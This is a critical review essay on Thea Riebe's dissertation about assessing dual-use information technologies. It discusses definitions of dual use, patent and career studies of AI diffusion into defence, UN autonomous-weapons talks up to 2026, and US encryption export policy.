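# Thea Riebe's dissertation on assessing dual-use information and communication technologies

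## What the dissertation asks and how it defines dual use

Dual-use technology serves both civilian and military purposes, or can do both good and harm. A standard example is the large-scale synthesis of ammonia, which Fritz Haber and Carl Bosch developed around 1910. It provides fertiliser to grow food for about half the world's population, and it also helped to create the explosives industry. Physicists, chemists and biologists have debated such cases for decades, but computer scientists have said less about them. Thea Riebe's doctoral dissertation, *Technology Assessment of Dual-Use ICTs* (2023), is an attempt to fill this gap. It covers information and communication technologies (ICTs), which include software, networks and artificial intelligence (AI). Riebe asks how to assess the dual-use risks of these technologies, and answers with eight studies on subjects ranging from AI patents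 and autonomous weapons to encryption and cybersecurity monitoring.

### Publication and authorship

Riebe wrote the dissertation at the Technical University of Darmstadt, in the research group Science and Technology for Peace and Security (PEASEC). According to PEASEC, her first degrees were in international studies and peace research. She submitted the dissertation to the computer science department in September 2022 and defended it on 7 November (PEASEC, 2022). The first referee was her supervisor, Christian Reuter, a computer scientist who heads the group. The second was Alfred Nordmann, a philosopher of technology whom she had assisted as a student in an older Darmstadt working group on science and armament. The university put a free version online in 2023, and Springer Vieweg published the e-book on 30 June of that year. A search found no reviews of the book, only catalogue entries,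 booksellers' listings and the group's own pages.

The dissertation consists of a synopsis, which sets out the concepts and draws the results together, followed by eight peer-reviewed, co-authored papers published between 2020 and 2023. Riebe explains who did what for each paper, and the co-authors confirmed her account. She describes herself as the leading author of all eight and is first author of all but the AI patent study, which lists her colleague Stefka Schmid first. Schmid found the data, devised the codes and did the coding for that paper and for the one on autonomous weapons, and also coded the LinkedIn profiles for a study of defence careers. Philipp Imperatori, a former student, drafted the research design of the encryption paper. Julian Bäumler ran the interviews and the focus group for one of the cybersecurity studies, and Tristan Wirth, another former student, programmed the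 resulting alert system. Riebe mainly contributed the questions, the framing and the discussion sections, though she also handled the first ten interviews with teams that respond to cybersecurity incidents and drafted the questionnaire for a population survey. This division of labour is common in dissertations of this type, but it means that the framework in the synopsis can be credited to her more than any single finding can.

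### Three definitions, and whose security they protect

Scholars have not agreed on what dual use means, and one survey that Riebe cites lists five meanings. She works with three and sorts them by asking who or what needs protecting. This question comes from critical security studies, a branch of international relations whose scholars treat security as something that people define and contest.

Export-control officials use a civil–military definition, under which goods, software and technology are dual use if they have both civilian and military applications or could help to spread weapons of mass destruction. The aim is to protect the state, so officials are concerned with goods that may shift military superiority or weaken deterrence.

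In 2010, the philosopher John Forge proposed a definition based on weapons. An item, which can be knowledge as well as an object, is dual use if weapons were not its main purpose but there is a sufficiently high risk that someone can use it to design or produce a weapon, or a sufficiently great threat that someone can use it in an improvised one. Riebe classes this definition under national security too, but she notes that it includes terrorists and other non-state groups, which shifts some attention away from states and their armies. In *Dual-Use Information Technology*, Riebe, Schmid and Reuter (2024) point out that the definition misses technology that hurts people without being part of a weapon.

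The remaining definition comes from the life sciences. The World Health Organization applies the term "dual use research of concern" to research that promises a benefit but that others could easily misapply to do harm. This definition focuses on protecting people, and Riebe connects it with human security, a concept she takes from the political scientist Mary Kaldor, who believes that pursuing national security can leave individuals less safe.

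Riebe takes robotics as a field that raises all three concerns. Image recognition, software that identifies objects or faces in pictures, shows how much the definitions can differ. Under the civil–military definition, it matters that the same method can sort holiday photographs and find vehicles in drone footage. The concern is that a rival army could use it, so an official would ask who buys the software and where it goes. Under Forge's narrower definition, the official would ask how likely it is that someone could mount this particular program on a gun or an explosive-laden hobby drone so that it picks the targets. A program that detects skin cancer would probably not count as dual use under this definition, even if military hospitals used it. The benefit-and-harm definition can apply without an army or a weapon, as when a police force uses face recognition to identify demonstrators. The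 government may say that this benefits national security, but it makes the people in the crowd less safe.

The definitions also organize the synopsis. Riebe pairs the civil–military definition with tracking how knowledge moves between sectors, Forge's weapons-based definition with rules, and the benefit-and-harm definition with design. The fit is loose in places. Encryption, one of her two cases on rules, is placed under Forge's definition, although states have controlled its export as a good with civilian and military uses, which is almost exactly the civil–military definition.

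### Is information technology too general for the label?

Riebe argues that biology's existing guidelines for research of concern fit some ICTs but not others. Malicious software resembles a biological weapon in that it is hard to trace to its author, attractive to weaker actors and unpredictable in the damage it spreads. But guidelines written for laboratories do not cover the questions about military advantage that autonomous systems raise, or governments that want technology for surveillance. There is also some evidence of demand for guidelines in ICT research. In a survey that Riebe cites, 11% of senior editors at engineering and technology journals said they had had to consider dual-use questions, though it is unclear how much of computer science the survey covered.

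Herbert Lin, a specialist in cyber policy, raised a more basic doubt in *Governance of Information Technology and Cyber Weapons*, a chapter in a 2016 volume from the American Academy of Arts and Sciences. The chapter begins by describing how much of ordinary life depends on computers, from payrolls to the delivery of food and water. As Riebe reports his argument, communication and information are general-purpose, so ICT is not dual use in the way that physics, chemistry or biology is, and control regimes like those for the older fields are hard to imagine. The Academy's *Concluding Observations* to the same volume take a similar view, ranking nuclear technology as the most open to governance, information technology as the least, and biology in between.

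The objection has force because officials cannot use a label that applies to everything to decide what to control. Riebe, citing David Resnik's work on the life sciences, makes the related point that a definition can be so wide that it covers harmless research or so narrow that it misses dangerous work. She does not try to refute Lin, and she accepts that the spread and use of ICT look difficult to govern. She uses case studies rather than assessing ICT as a whole because a technology's effects depend on its features and on where people apply it.

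That reply is reasonable for a weapon system or a monitoring tool, which has a recognisable purpose and a limited set of users. It works less well for methods such as image recognition, which is a single technology but still general-purpose, so Lin's problem also arises for individual technologies. Riebe can say that controlling access is only one of several responses, and that designers and researchers can act where an export office cannot.

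### Technology assessment and the problem of timing

The dissertation uses the framework of technology assessment, the study of a technology's likely effects on society. The field was institutionalized in the United States through the Office of Technology Assessment, which published studies for Congress between 1972 and 1995. Riebe follows the German philosopher Armin Grunwald, who says the field's three practical aims are to advise policymakers, take part in public debate and contribute to the making of technology. Practitioners of technology assessment want an alternative to trial and error, especially when an error would be irreversible.

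Technology assessors have little enforcement power. In a 2024 article, *TA for human security*, Sinozic-Martinez and Jahnel also combine Kaldor's ideas with technology assessment. They compare the field with the communities that grew up around arms control and cybersecurity. They credit it with a focus on individual rights, but find that it lacks the governance frameworks and industry support that the other two have.

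The other difficulty is the Collingridge dilemma, a problem of timing that David Collingridge described in 1980: "When change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen". By the time the need is clear, change has become slow and expensive. Dual use makes the dilemma worse because a forecast of misuse would have to cover every possible application. For example, a laboratory with a new image-recognition method could still alter or withhold it, but does not know who will use it. By the time its users are known, ten years later, the method is in millions of devices.

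Riebe does not claim to solve this, but she proposes continued monitoring to catch signs of military interest early, and intervening while a system is still being designed. She also takes up Nordmann's suggestion that assessors should worry less about the right moment and look at the wishes and visions that drive a technology. Riebe, Schmid and Reuter (2026), in *Creative Uses of IT*, add the precautionary principle as the philosopher Hans Jonas formulated it, which says that a pessimistic scenario should guide the decision over an optimistic one. Applied strictly, that rule would stop a good deal of ordinary software, since someone can nearly always imagine a harmful use for it.

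### Value Sensitive Design

For the drawing board, Riebe uses Value Sensitive Design (VSD), a method that the computer scientist Batya Friedman and colleagues developed. It has three kinds of investigation:

- **Conceptual:** the designers work out whom the system will affect, both its users and people who never touch it, and which values are likely to matter to them.
- **Empirical:** they check and extend that picture with interviews, surveys or observation in the setting where people will use the system.
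- **Technical:** they look for design choices that support the values they have decided to put first.

Suppose a shop wants a camera that counts its customers. The manager is a direct stakeholder, and passers-by, who may care about privacy, are indirect stakeholders. Interviews might show that the staff fear being watched. Riebe derives design requirements from values in steps taken from the philosopher Ibo van de Poel. A value (privacy) leads to a norm (keep no identifiable pictures), and the norm leads to a requirement (delete each frame once the software has counted the people in it). Values often conflict. The manager may want to keep the footage in case of theft, and the method makes that conflict explicit, so the designers have to resolve it and can record their reasons.

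The designers should then repeat the process, because a new system changes the setting they studied. But Riebe cites a review of 17 VSD projects in which only four allowed for this, and many had no sound way of identifying stakeholders.

### From Tucker's sequence to three research questions

Riebe connects these parts with a decision framework adapted from Jonathan Tucker, an arms-control specialist who wrote about emerging biological and chemical technologies. Tucker's three steps are to monitor new technologies, assess the risk of those that look worrying, and choose measures to govern them.

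Riebe changes Tucker's steps in two ways. First, she uses "assessment" for the whole process and makes monitoring and governance parts of it, because deciding to call something dual use already takes an assessment, and so does choosing between rules. Second, she adds design as another part because, she argues, the design of ICT itself shapes society. This addition suits software, which its makers can keep changing long after release. The drawback of the first change is that no particular part of Riebe's version includes judging how dangerous a technology is, which Tucker assigns to his middle step.

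The research questions reflect this. Riebe asks:

1. What are suitable methods to monitor the diffusion of dual-use ICT innovations, meaning their passage between civilian and defence research?
2. How do governments and other bodies govern dual-use technologies, given the trade-offs between different concepts of security?
3. How can VSD support the assessment of dual-use ICT and so help to prevent harmful use?

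Two papers address the first research question and two the second. The four cybersecurity papers address the third. The questions are about how to assess dual-use technologies or how governance works. The dissertation does not rank technologies by risk.

### Side effects or deliberate abuse?

Technology assessors distinguish intended from unintended consequences, and main effects from side effects. Riebe follows the technology scholars Wolfgang Liebert and Jan Schmidt in classifying dual use as an unintended side effect. This premise of her framework is open to challenge because some misuse is deliberate, such as a terrorist's use of a drone. Riebe herself writes two pages earlier that people might misuse security-relevant technologies with malicious intent.

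In *Monitoring new and emerging technologies in order to prevent extremism* (2025), Christian Büscher of the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology (KIT) and Isabel Kusche of the University of Bamberg centre a critique of the whole field on this point. They argue that technology assessors have hardly discussed intentional harm, and that the idea of dual use does not fix this omission. The idea implies that responsible developers can recognise the dangerous potential of what they make, which is doubtful for anything as malleable as software. Büscher and Kusche prefer to speak of affordances, the uses that a technology offers to a particular person with particular aims. An extremist may see uses for a tool that its makers never considered, and ignore others that look obvious to outsiders.

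They tried the approach in a 2021 survey of experts on extremism and technology. The group was small; of the 64 people they identified, 25 answered the first round and 17 completed both. One expert thought deepfakes would make propaganda more effective, while another expected little change because propagandists already edit their videos and their audiences know it. A third raised a new possibility, that extremists could use machine learning to search court proceedings for legal loopholes. Büscher and Kusche concede that such a survey can only capture what the experts can imagine.

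The two views differ partly over whose intention counts, because the misuse that a developer sees as a side effect is what the attacker intends. Riebe's classification focuses on the people who can still change the design, and it covers harm that nobody planned, such as a monitoring tool gradually becoming a means of surveillance. But it obscures how attackers adapt, since a person who wants to misuse a program, unlike a side effect such as pollution, will look for a way round its safeguards. VSD has the same weakness, because designers consult stakeholders to serve their values, and nobody wants to serve an attacker's. Riebe proposes adding misuse scenarios and threat models to the conceptual and empirical steps. That would help, but none of her eight studies is about extremists or criminals, so Büscher and Kusche's complaint on this point also applies to the dissertation, although they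 cite only an earlier chapter by Riebe and Reuter.

Büscher and Kusche's approach requires deciding who the malevolent users are before studying them, which they admit ends any claim to neutrality. Riebe's approach avoids this drawback. In Büscher and Kusche's scheme, the police and security services count as well-meaning actors whose technology may have unintended consequences. Riebe's use of human security makes it easier to ask whether the state itself is the source of the harm. The terms "side effect" and "abuse" also don't describe an army that openly and lawfully adopts a civilian invention, which is what most people mean when they call a technology dual use.

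## Does AI knowledge pass between civilian and defence research?

Riebe's first research question is how to monitor diffusion between civilian and defence research. If AI methods move easily from civilian laboratories to arms manufacturers, officials who watch only the arms industry will notice new military uses too late. If the methods hardly move, monitoring a few dozen firms may be enough. Two of her eight studies look for this movement, one in the careers of people in the German arms industry and the other in European patents, and both report very little. However, reports of armed forces using commercial AI suggest that AI can reach them by routes that neither study could detect.

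### Reasons to expect diffusion, and reasons not to

AI methods such as image recognition are useful to both civilians and armies. They are also intangible, so they can be copied at almost no cost and there is no physical shipment for customs officers to inspect. Stowsky, whom Riebe cites, argued in 2004 that ICT had already made civilian and military systems more interchangeable and commercial products more attractive to armies. A firm can also lower its costs by developing one product for both markets. Verbruggen, another of Riebe's sources, expects AI to enter weapons through many small steps of automation, with no obvious point at which a limit is passed.

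The opposite view is older, and Jon Schmid (2017), in *The Diffusion of Military Technology*, calls it the prevailing one among scholars. (He is not the Stefka Schmid who co-wrote several of Riebe's papers.) Proponents of this view describe the civilian and defence sectors as largely separate. Civilian firms release new products every year or every few years in response to customers, while a weapons programme can run for decades to one buyer's specifications. Classification and export rules keep results inside the defence sector. Military performance requirements make products too expensive for civilian buyers, and the accounting rules for defence contracts deter new firms from entering. Meunier and Bellais, who studied drone patents, likewise found that many sectors work "in silos". In their account, knowing how to fit a system together can matter more than knowing its parts, so knowledge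 moves most easily between organisations that already resemble each other.

The two views are partly compatible because they concern knowledge moving in different directions. Secrecy stops military knowledge from getting out, but it does little to stop an arms manufacturer from reading a civilian paper or hiring its author. Older studies mostly examine whether defence research benefits the civilian economy, while the worry about AI is mostly that civilian inventions will end up in weapons.

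The evidence for a barrier is mixed even for knowledge moving from defence to civilian research. Jon Schmid tested the prevailing view that military technologies spread less, using patents from organisations that supply armed forces and later citations to measure how far the technologies spread. After controlling for other factors, he found no statistically significant difference between military and civilian technologies. Whether a government agency or a firm held the patent made no difference either, but military technologies from organisations with more patenting experience spread further.

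Calo, Kramer and Tomasone (2026) also cite two studies from 2025, one on the United States and one on the mostly rich countries of the OECD, which found that public spending on defence research can have large side benefits for civilian industries. Most of Riebe's data is on Germany, and according to the University of Mannheim's *Increased Military Spending May Not Lead to Economic Return*, the economists Krebs and Kaczmarczyk consider the existing German studies insufficient to confirm such a benefit. Spending can also help civilian industries that use no military inventions, for example by paying for university laboratories or by giving a new industry its first large customer. It can therefore have a large effect even when there are few citations between patents.

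### Half of the careers crossed sectors

In *Measuring Spillover Effects from Defense to Civilian Sectors*, Riebe, Schmid and Reuter (2020) studied people's careers instead of patents, because engineers who change employers take along unwritten know-how that a patent search cannot find. They searched LinkedIn for current and former employees of the German arms manufacturers Hensoldt, Rheinmetall and Krauss-Maffei Wegmann. They coded the first 513 of 1,100 results by hand, recording the positions each person held for longer than six months between January 2009 and March 2019 and labelling each employer as civilian or defence.

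They expected little knowledge to pass from defence to civilian firms, a hypothesis they took from Jon Schmid's article. They quote his sentence about the sector's culture, policy and market structure impeding diffusion, but that sentence summarises a view he went on to test, and his own data contradict it.

The main result is a comparison of three groups:

| Share of positions in defence | Mean number of positions | Fewest positions possible |
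|---|---|---|
| All | 3.24 | 1 |
| Half or more, but not all | 4.02 | 2 |
| Less than half | 4.61 | 3 |

Riebe and colleagues describe their averages as job changes per person, but the figures count positions held. The 513 people in the sample held 1,926 positions, an average of 3.75 each, which is the average number of "changes" reported. The average number of moves is therefore one lower. The researchers conclude that people who stay in defence change jobs less often, and that knowledge is less likely to leave with them.

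The method itself produces part of this pattern. Everyone in the sample had held at least one defence position, so a person with only one job could only belong to the all-defence group. People needed at least three positions for fewer than half of them to be in defence. The last column of the table, which is not in the paper, shows that the minimum rises in the same order as the means. People with more jobs also had more chances to work outside defence. Suppose everyone starts at an arms manufacturer and tosses a coin to choose the sector of each later job. Half of the people with two jobs would stay entirely in defence, but only one in 16 of those with five would. The all-defence group would have the fewest jobs on average, even though working in defence had no effect on how often people moved.

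The statistics contain a smaller problem. The researchers used an analysis of variance, which tests whether group means differ by more than chance, and reported F(3,509) = 18.13 with p = 0.0071. Three groups and 513 people should give 2 and 510 degrees of freedom, and an F value that large would give a p-value far below one in a million. The error probably does not affect the finding that the groups differ, since the comparisons between pairs of groups are also significant, but readers cannot reconstruct the test.

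A more basic problem is that it is unclear what would count as low diffusion. Of the 513 people, 257 had worked only in defence, which Riebe and colleagues treat as support for their hypothesis. The other 256 had also held about 560 civilian jobs between them. An industry is not obviously closed when half of the people sampled have worked outside it within ten years. A comparison with carmakers or medical-device firms, for example, would help. The researchers drew a control group of 62 people from civilian research companies but report no results for it.

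They acknowledge other limits. They did not analyse the direction of the moves, so an engineer who left a carmaker for Rheinmetall counts the same as one who went the other way. They also could not measure how much knowledge people took with them. The study covers the whole workforce of these firms, including people who have nothing to do with AI.

The LinkedIn method also depends on classifying each company as either civilian or defence. The ESM, the euro area's rescue fund, notes that defence sales average only about 60% of revenue at many defence groups. The method would miss an engineer who moves from the military to the civilian division of such a group, because the employer stays the same.

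### No citations between AI and weapons

In *Dual-Use and Trustworthy?*, Schmid, Riebe and Reuter (2022) studied AI using a patent citation network, which shows which patents cite which others. A citation suggests that an inventor drew on earlier work, although people sometimes cite patents for other reasons. The researchers searched a European database for patents from EU member states dated between January 2008 and June 2018. They represented AI with class G06N, which covers computer systems based on special computational models such as neural networks, and weapons and ammunition with classes F41 and F42.

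The search produced 5,365 patents, of which only 724 cited another patent. Those 724 made 2,438 citations, none of which linked an AI patent with a weapons patent. Of these citations, 524 came from AI patents, 1,890 from weapons patents and 24 from an unknown origin.

The result of zero out of 2,438 may not be decisive, because the method could miss indirect links. Only 14.6% of the AI patents cited other patents in G06N, though this was the largest single group. AI patents evidently draw on many classes, and weapons patents could draw on AI just as indirectly. For example, a missile manufacturer that uses a neural network to read infrared images might cite a patent on image processing, and the link to AI would not appear. Schmid and colleagues note that weapons inventions have benefited from civilian classes in the past. The 4,641 patents without citations, 87% of the total, could not provide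 evidence either way.

A patent class also says little about who owns an invention, so the researchers drew a second network of the companies behind the German patents. They counted a company as defence if it was among the world's 100 largest arms sellers, as ranked by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, or if arms made up more than half of its sales. (Under this rule ThyssenKrupp would be a defence company. The LinkedIn researchers had left it out as mainly civilian, because arms were only 4% of its sales.)

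Here, too, they found almost no diffusion. Most of the AI citations were between civilian organisations, and only one was between defence companies, when Airbus cited Lockheed Martin. Civilian organisations cited defence companies' patents three times. Rheinmetall cited 231 of its own patents.

The study found some signs of contact between the sectors, but these were within companies. A few defence companies held both AI and weapons patents, and 72 pairs of citing and cited weapons patents came from companies that usually produce for civilian markets. This is perhaps the study's most useful result, because a company that employs both kinds of engineer can move an idea between departments without the transfer appearing in citations. It also fits the drone researchers' point that organisation matters more than the individual component.

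### What civilian and military projects emphasise

In the second half of the patent paper, Schmid and colleagues examine whether civilian and military projects stress different parts of the European Commission's 2019 *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*, whose values include robustness, accuracy and respect for human dignity. They chose 13 documents from Fraunhofer IOSB, a German research institute with both civilian and military units, and counted words that stood for particular values.

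| Value | Military documents | Civilian documents |
|---|---|---|
| Explainability | 7 | 76 |
| Assistance to humans | 76 | 601 |
| Robustness | 13 | 1 |
| Accuracy | 50 | 25 |
| Safety and security | 32 | 29 |

They conclude that military projects give more weight to robustness and accuracy, and civilian projects to explainability and other human-centred values. This is plausible, since a driver or a surgeon may want to know why a system recommends something, while a commander may worry more about a system failing in combat.

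However, these are raw counts, and the researchers do not give the total length of either set of documents. Across all categories, the civilian documents contain about twice as many hits as the military ones (2,132 against 1,069), which suggests that the civilian texts are longer. Halving the civilian figures as a rough correction leaves explainability at 38 to 7, so the main contrasts remain. The correction matters more for safety. Riebe writes in the synopsis that military research addresses safety more often, but the raw counts of 32 and 29 barely show this, and it becomes clear only after such a correction.

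The coding is a bigger concern. One quotation offered as evidence of explainability comes from a paper on automated driving and praises the "expressiveness" of a method for planning a vehicle's path. In that field, the word normally refers to the range of paths a method can represent, not to whether a person can follow its reasoning. The same paper is used as an example of military robustness, although the list of documents classes it as civilian. A web page cited for the importance of information quality in military work is also listed as civilian.

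The sample has only seven military and six civilian documents, so one long paper can shift the totals a lot, and Schmid and colleagues say that the selection is not representative. The comparison also cannot show that the EU's principles spread from one sector to the other, because all five scientific papers in the sample date from 2014 to 2016, before the guidelines existed. It is better understood as a trial of a method that an assessor could use to check project descriptions for early signs that researchers have a military user in mind.

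### Commercial AI in military systems

Schmid and colleagues list several things their patent search would miss. Governments can keep patents secret, and companies can protect software through copyright or as a trade secret. European examiners require a technical effect that goes beyond the normal running of a program, so some AI is never patented. The researchers also left out patents in robotics and aerospace that did not fall under G06N. A company may also rent machine learning from a supplier instead of developing its own.

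The omission of renting and buying now looks serious. Newsweek reported in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (November 2026) that Maven, the software company Palantir's AI-enabled system, helped to strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours during the US-Israeli war on Iran. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used...* (June 2026), Maven reportedly ran Claude, the language model that Anthropic sells to businesses and the public.

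Schmid and colleagues found no evidence of this sequence, in which AI has civilian uses first and military ones later. Their finding may still be correct for the patents they examined. The data were European, the company analysis was limited to Germany, and the search ended more than four years before the release of ChatGPT. But even if they had covered the United States in 2026, a purchase of this kind would not have appeared in their network, because a customer does not have to cite a supplier's patents.

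In this case, the product has arguably spread while the knowledge of how to build it has stayed with Anthropic. That distinction matters to an economist who studies innovation or a government that wants to develop its own models, but less to an assessor of dual-use risks, who wants to know what armed forces can do with the technology. An army with access to a capable model can use it for intelligence or targeting without understanding how its makers trained it.

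It is hard, even for the seller, to track how a purchased AI system is used. The Next Web reported that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, did not know what role, if any, Claude had played in a strike that killed about 120 children at a school in Minab, though he said a human makes the final decision. The Pentagon had not released its findings on the strike by late November, according to Newsweek. An outside assessor who relies on public data will usually know less than the supplier.

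### What assessors could monitor

Riebe proposes three public sources for monitoring dual-use ICT:

| Source | What to examine | Method |
|---|---|---|
| Scientific publications | Authors and citation networks | Bibliographic, trend and network analysis |
| Patents | Citation networks, owners and technical features | Network and qualitative analysis |
| Social media and blogs | Text and images | Network and content analysis |

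Scientific publications are probably the most promising of these for AI, since many researchers publish a method well before anyone sells a product based on it. The number of publications doubles about every 17 years, so Riebe expects that assessors will need machine learning to find the important trends. The EU has already supported a tool, TIM Dual-use, that searches abstracts, patents and descriptions of EU projects for centres of dual-use research.

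Schmid and colleagues advise technology assessors to focus on other places where businesses and research bodies exchange knowledge, instead of on patents. In the synopsis, Riebe still sees great potential in patent citation networks and counts the AI study among her contributions to monitoring. Patents can show who is active in a field and which companies work on both AI and weapons, but a lack of citations does not mean that no knowledge is passing between civilian and defence research.

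Career data could be more informative if researchers looked at skills as well as employers. Riebe and colleagues mention an earlier study that searched LinkedIn profiles for the skills of people in the US cyber reserve, and a similar search might show when machine-learning specialists join arms manufacturers. It would also be more intrusive, as the researchers warn that skills and job changes together can identify a person even in anonymised data. They left job titles out of their own analysis partly for this reason.

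Monitoring also requires repeated measurements, and each study made only one. A second patent search, covering the years since 2018, would show whether the absence of links between the two sectors was lasting or a matter of timing. To catch cases like Maven, assessors would need procurement records and contracts between AI companies and defence ministries, which Riebe's table does not include, as far as governments make them public.

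## Can rules control dual-use technology? Autonomous weapons, encryption and university research

Monitoring is useful only if someone can act on the findings, so Riebe's second research question is about governance. Governments can restrict listed goods or functions by law, as they do with nuclear components. But if Lin is right that ICT is too general-purpose for such controls, governments may have to accept that the controls won't cover widely used software. Researchers and companies could also govern themselves. Riebe's two papers on rules cover UN talks about autonomous weapons and US policy on encryption. Her later chapters with Schmid and Reuter add spyware, AI and a review procedure at her own university.

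### What delegates said about autonomous weapons

Lethal autonomous weapon systems (LAWS) select and attack targets without human intervention. States discuss them under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), whose protocols already restrict landmines and blinding lasers. Campaigners want a rule requiring "meaningful human control" over the use of force, meaning control that is real and informed. In *Meaningful Human Control of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2020), Riebe, Schmid and Reuter asked which values such control would depend on. They treated the question as the conceptual step of value sensitive design (VSD), with states and campaign groups as the stakeholders.

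They collected 43 documents around the two meetings that the CCW's expert group held in 2018, and labelled passages by theme. They found 23 values, a term they use broadly for qualities that participants considered important. These are some of the counts:

| Value | Coded passages |
|---|---|
| Time | 77 |
| Predictability | 74 |
| Reliability | 70 |
| Productivity | 64 |
| Accountability | 58 |
| Explainability | 53 |
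| Safety | 50 |
| Human intervention | 21 |
| Accurate flow of information | 14 |

Time's first place is doubtful, because it leads predictability by only three passages. The researchers write that the "time" label also covered remarks about warfare and even phrases such as "in the meantime".

They also sorted 1,176 passages by how they described the relationship between humans and machines. Of these, 49% placed humans above the technology, 27% treated technology as an independent actor or a driving force, and 27% described the two as interacting as rough equals. These shares add up to 103%, more than rounding can explain, but a small error would not change which group is largest.

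States rarely used the phrase "meaningful human control". Those that did, such as Pakistan and Brazil, wanted to ban lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS). The phrase was otherwise used by groups such as the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots and the International Committee of the Red Cross. Estonia denied that it reflected a new or emerging norm of international law. Many states still spoke of human control without calling it "meaningful", so the disagreement was mostly about how much control is enough. Estonia and Finland argued in a joint paper that humans need not exercise this control at the moment of the attack. On that view, an officer who programs a drone's search area an hour beforehand could have meaningful control, whereas a campaigner might require someone to watch the screen and be able to stop the strike.

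### From counted passages to design advice

Riebe and colleagues conclude that designers should not let a weapon fire automatically once it has identified a target, and should give the operator enough time to intervene. They add that the interface could require the operator to approve or reject each attack, and could list the steps the system took to detect the target. If a drone's software classified a lorry as a missile launcher, for example, the operator would see that the software relied on the vehicle's outline and heat, and could reject the attack because farm lorries in the area look similar.

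In one of the documents Riebe and colleagues sampled, the US delegation objected that an operator might control every aspect of a weapon and still press the button reflexively whenever the system recommends a strike. Riebe and colleagues know of this problem, called automation bias, which is why they want the operator to have information as well as a button. But they do not say how much time the operator needs, or how many decisions one person can make in an hour before the checks become a formality. Giving the operator time to think also slows the system down, and speed is one of the reasons armies want autonomous weapons. An army that expects its enemy to react faster will be reluctant to build in a delay.

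The advice is sensible, but the counts support it only weakly. How often delegates mention a quality does not show how much it matters for control, and human intervention, which is central to the advice, came up only 21 times. The researchers also did not test an interface or interview operators.

The data also have problems. The sample deliberately gives more room to the states that dominated the debate, especially Western ones, and adds documents from the arms industry and whistleblowers. Riebe and colleagues did not measure whether a second coder would label the passages the same way, and they say that their figures only indicate relationships. They searched for associated words to find out which values went together, and report a 78% association between predictability and reliability. Elsewhere they treat such percentages as shares of a word's occurrences, but they used the text-mining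 package tm, whose standard function for this task calculates correlations. The figure is therefore probably a correlation of 0.78, which is still strong but does not mean that the words appeared together 78% of the time.

### The talks up to November 2026

The study recommended that states agree on a working definition based on a weapon's critical functions, above all selecting and attacking targets. The expert group has since moved in this direction. GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), a December draft, describes a combination of weapons and other components that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without intervention. The idea was already common in 2018, when a third of the passages on autonomy in Riebe's sample were about these functions, so the draft is not evidence of the study's influence.

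Agreeing on human control has been harder. Reaching Critical Will's *Group of Governmental Experts on autonomous weapons digs into details* (2025) describes a debate that September over the meaning of "context-appropriate human judgment and control". A year later, Human Rights Watch (2026) asked the group to add the word "human" to both "judgment" and "control". It also wanted to keep two provisions that resemble Riebe's design requirements, one letting only humans change a system's targets and one ensuring that someone can deactivate it. Turkey, by contrast, said it understood the references to control and human judgment as neither creating a new legal standard nor requiring constant, direct control, according to a UN transcript.

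The expert group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026, its chair told a UN committee. By then, support for going further had grown. In September 2025, 42 states had called the draft a sufficient basis for negotiations, and Automated Decision Research later put the number of supporters at over 70 in *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). At the CCW's review conference in November, the ICRC again urged members to preserve "meaningful human control" in *Autonomous weapons* (2026). Midway through the conference, 98 states supported a legally binding instrument, according to Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*.

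ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that on 21 November the conference of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) agreed only to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028, with no commitment to binding rules. The CCW has 128 parties and decides by consensus, so any one of them can block an agreement. In *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026), Magnus Løvold of the advocacy group Lex International writes about the last night of the talks. Russia reportedly objected to the word "negotiate" and to a mention of "prohibitions and restrictions", and both were gone from the text by 3:30 a.m. Løvold also blames the United States for weakening earlier drafts, and thinks that states which want a treaty will now have to pursue it elsewhere.

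The talks stalled because some military powers did not want to be bound, and the consensus rule let them block binding rules. Lin's argument about general-purpose technology does not explain this outcome, because the expert group found a provisional way to describe the weapons by what they do, without listing the software inside them.

### US encryption policy since the 1990s

Encryption is closer to what Lin had in mind, since it protects banking, messages and nearly every website. It scrambles data so only someone with the right key can read it. Key length is measured in bits, and each extra bit doubles the number of keys an attacker has to try.

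In *U.S. Security Policy* (2022), Riebe, Kühn, Imperatori and Reuter compare American export rules with the surveillance practices of the same period. They find it odd that encryption counts as dual use, because it is unlikely to become part of a weapon. They argue that governments restrict it to keep access to other people's data.

| Period | Export rules | Access to encrypted data |
|---|---|---|
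| 1990–2001 | Weapons list until 1996, then dual-use list; 56-bit threshold from 1998 | Clipper Chip (1993–1995) |
| 2001–2013 | Mass-market products exportable at any key length since 2000; less paperwork from 2010 | Weakened standards, hacking and data from companies |
| 2013–2021 | 56-bit threshold remains, with many exemptions | Pressure on companies as end-to-end encryption spreads |

The Clipper Chip was the US government's attempt to allow strong encryption and still be able to read the messages. The White House announced it in April 1993 as a voluntary module for telephones and similar devices. It used an 80-bit key, and every transmission carried an extra field for law enforcement. Police who intercepted a call could learn the chip's serial number from this field and, with a court order, get the matching keys from two government agencies, an arrangement called key escrow. Critics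 saw the stored keys as a step towards general surveillance, and anyone who wanted to keep messages from the police could add a second layer of encryption. The plan had failed by the end of 1995. Manufacturers sold or installed only about 10,000 to 15,000 devices, most of which the government bought.

The export rules then loosened. In 1996 President Clinton moved encryption software from the weapons list to the list of dual-use goods. From 2000, companies could export mass-market products with keys of any length, though some still needed a technical review. In 2010 the Obama administration replaced a 30-day review for most exporters with registration by email and an annual sales report.

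The formal threshold has stayed at 56 bits since 1998. The US standards agency recommends at least 112 bits until 2030 and 128 after that, so almost every serious product is above the threshold. Riebe and colleagues call the policy restrictive for this reason, but their list of exemptions suggests that most civilian sellers face little more than paperwork. Developers of open-source encryption only have to notify the Commerce Department by email.

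### Did looser rules turn companies into surveillance intermediaries?

In 2013 Edward Snowden revealed how the National Security Agency (NSA) had worked around encryption. Its BULLRUN programme, which began in 2000, weakened international standards and used supercomputers to break codes. Another programme, PRISM, gave it access to servers of companies including Google, Microsoft and Facebook.

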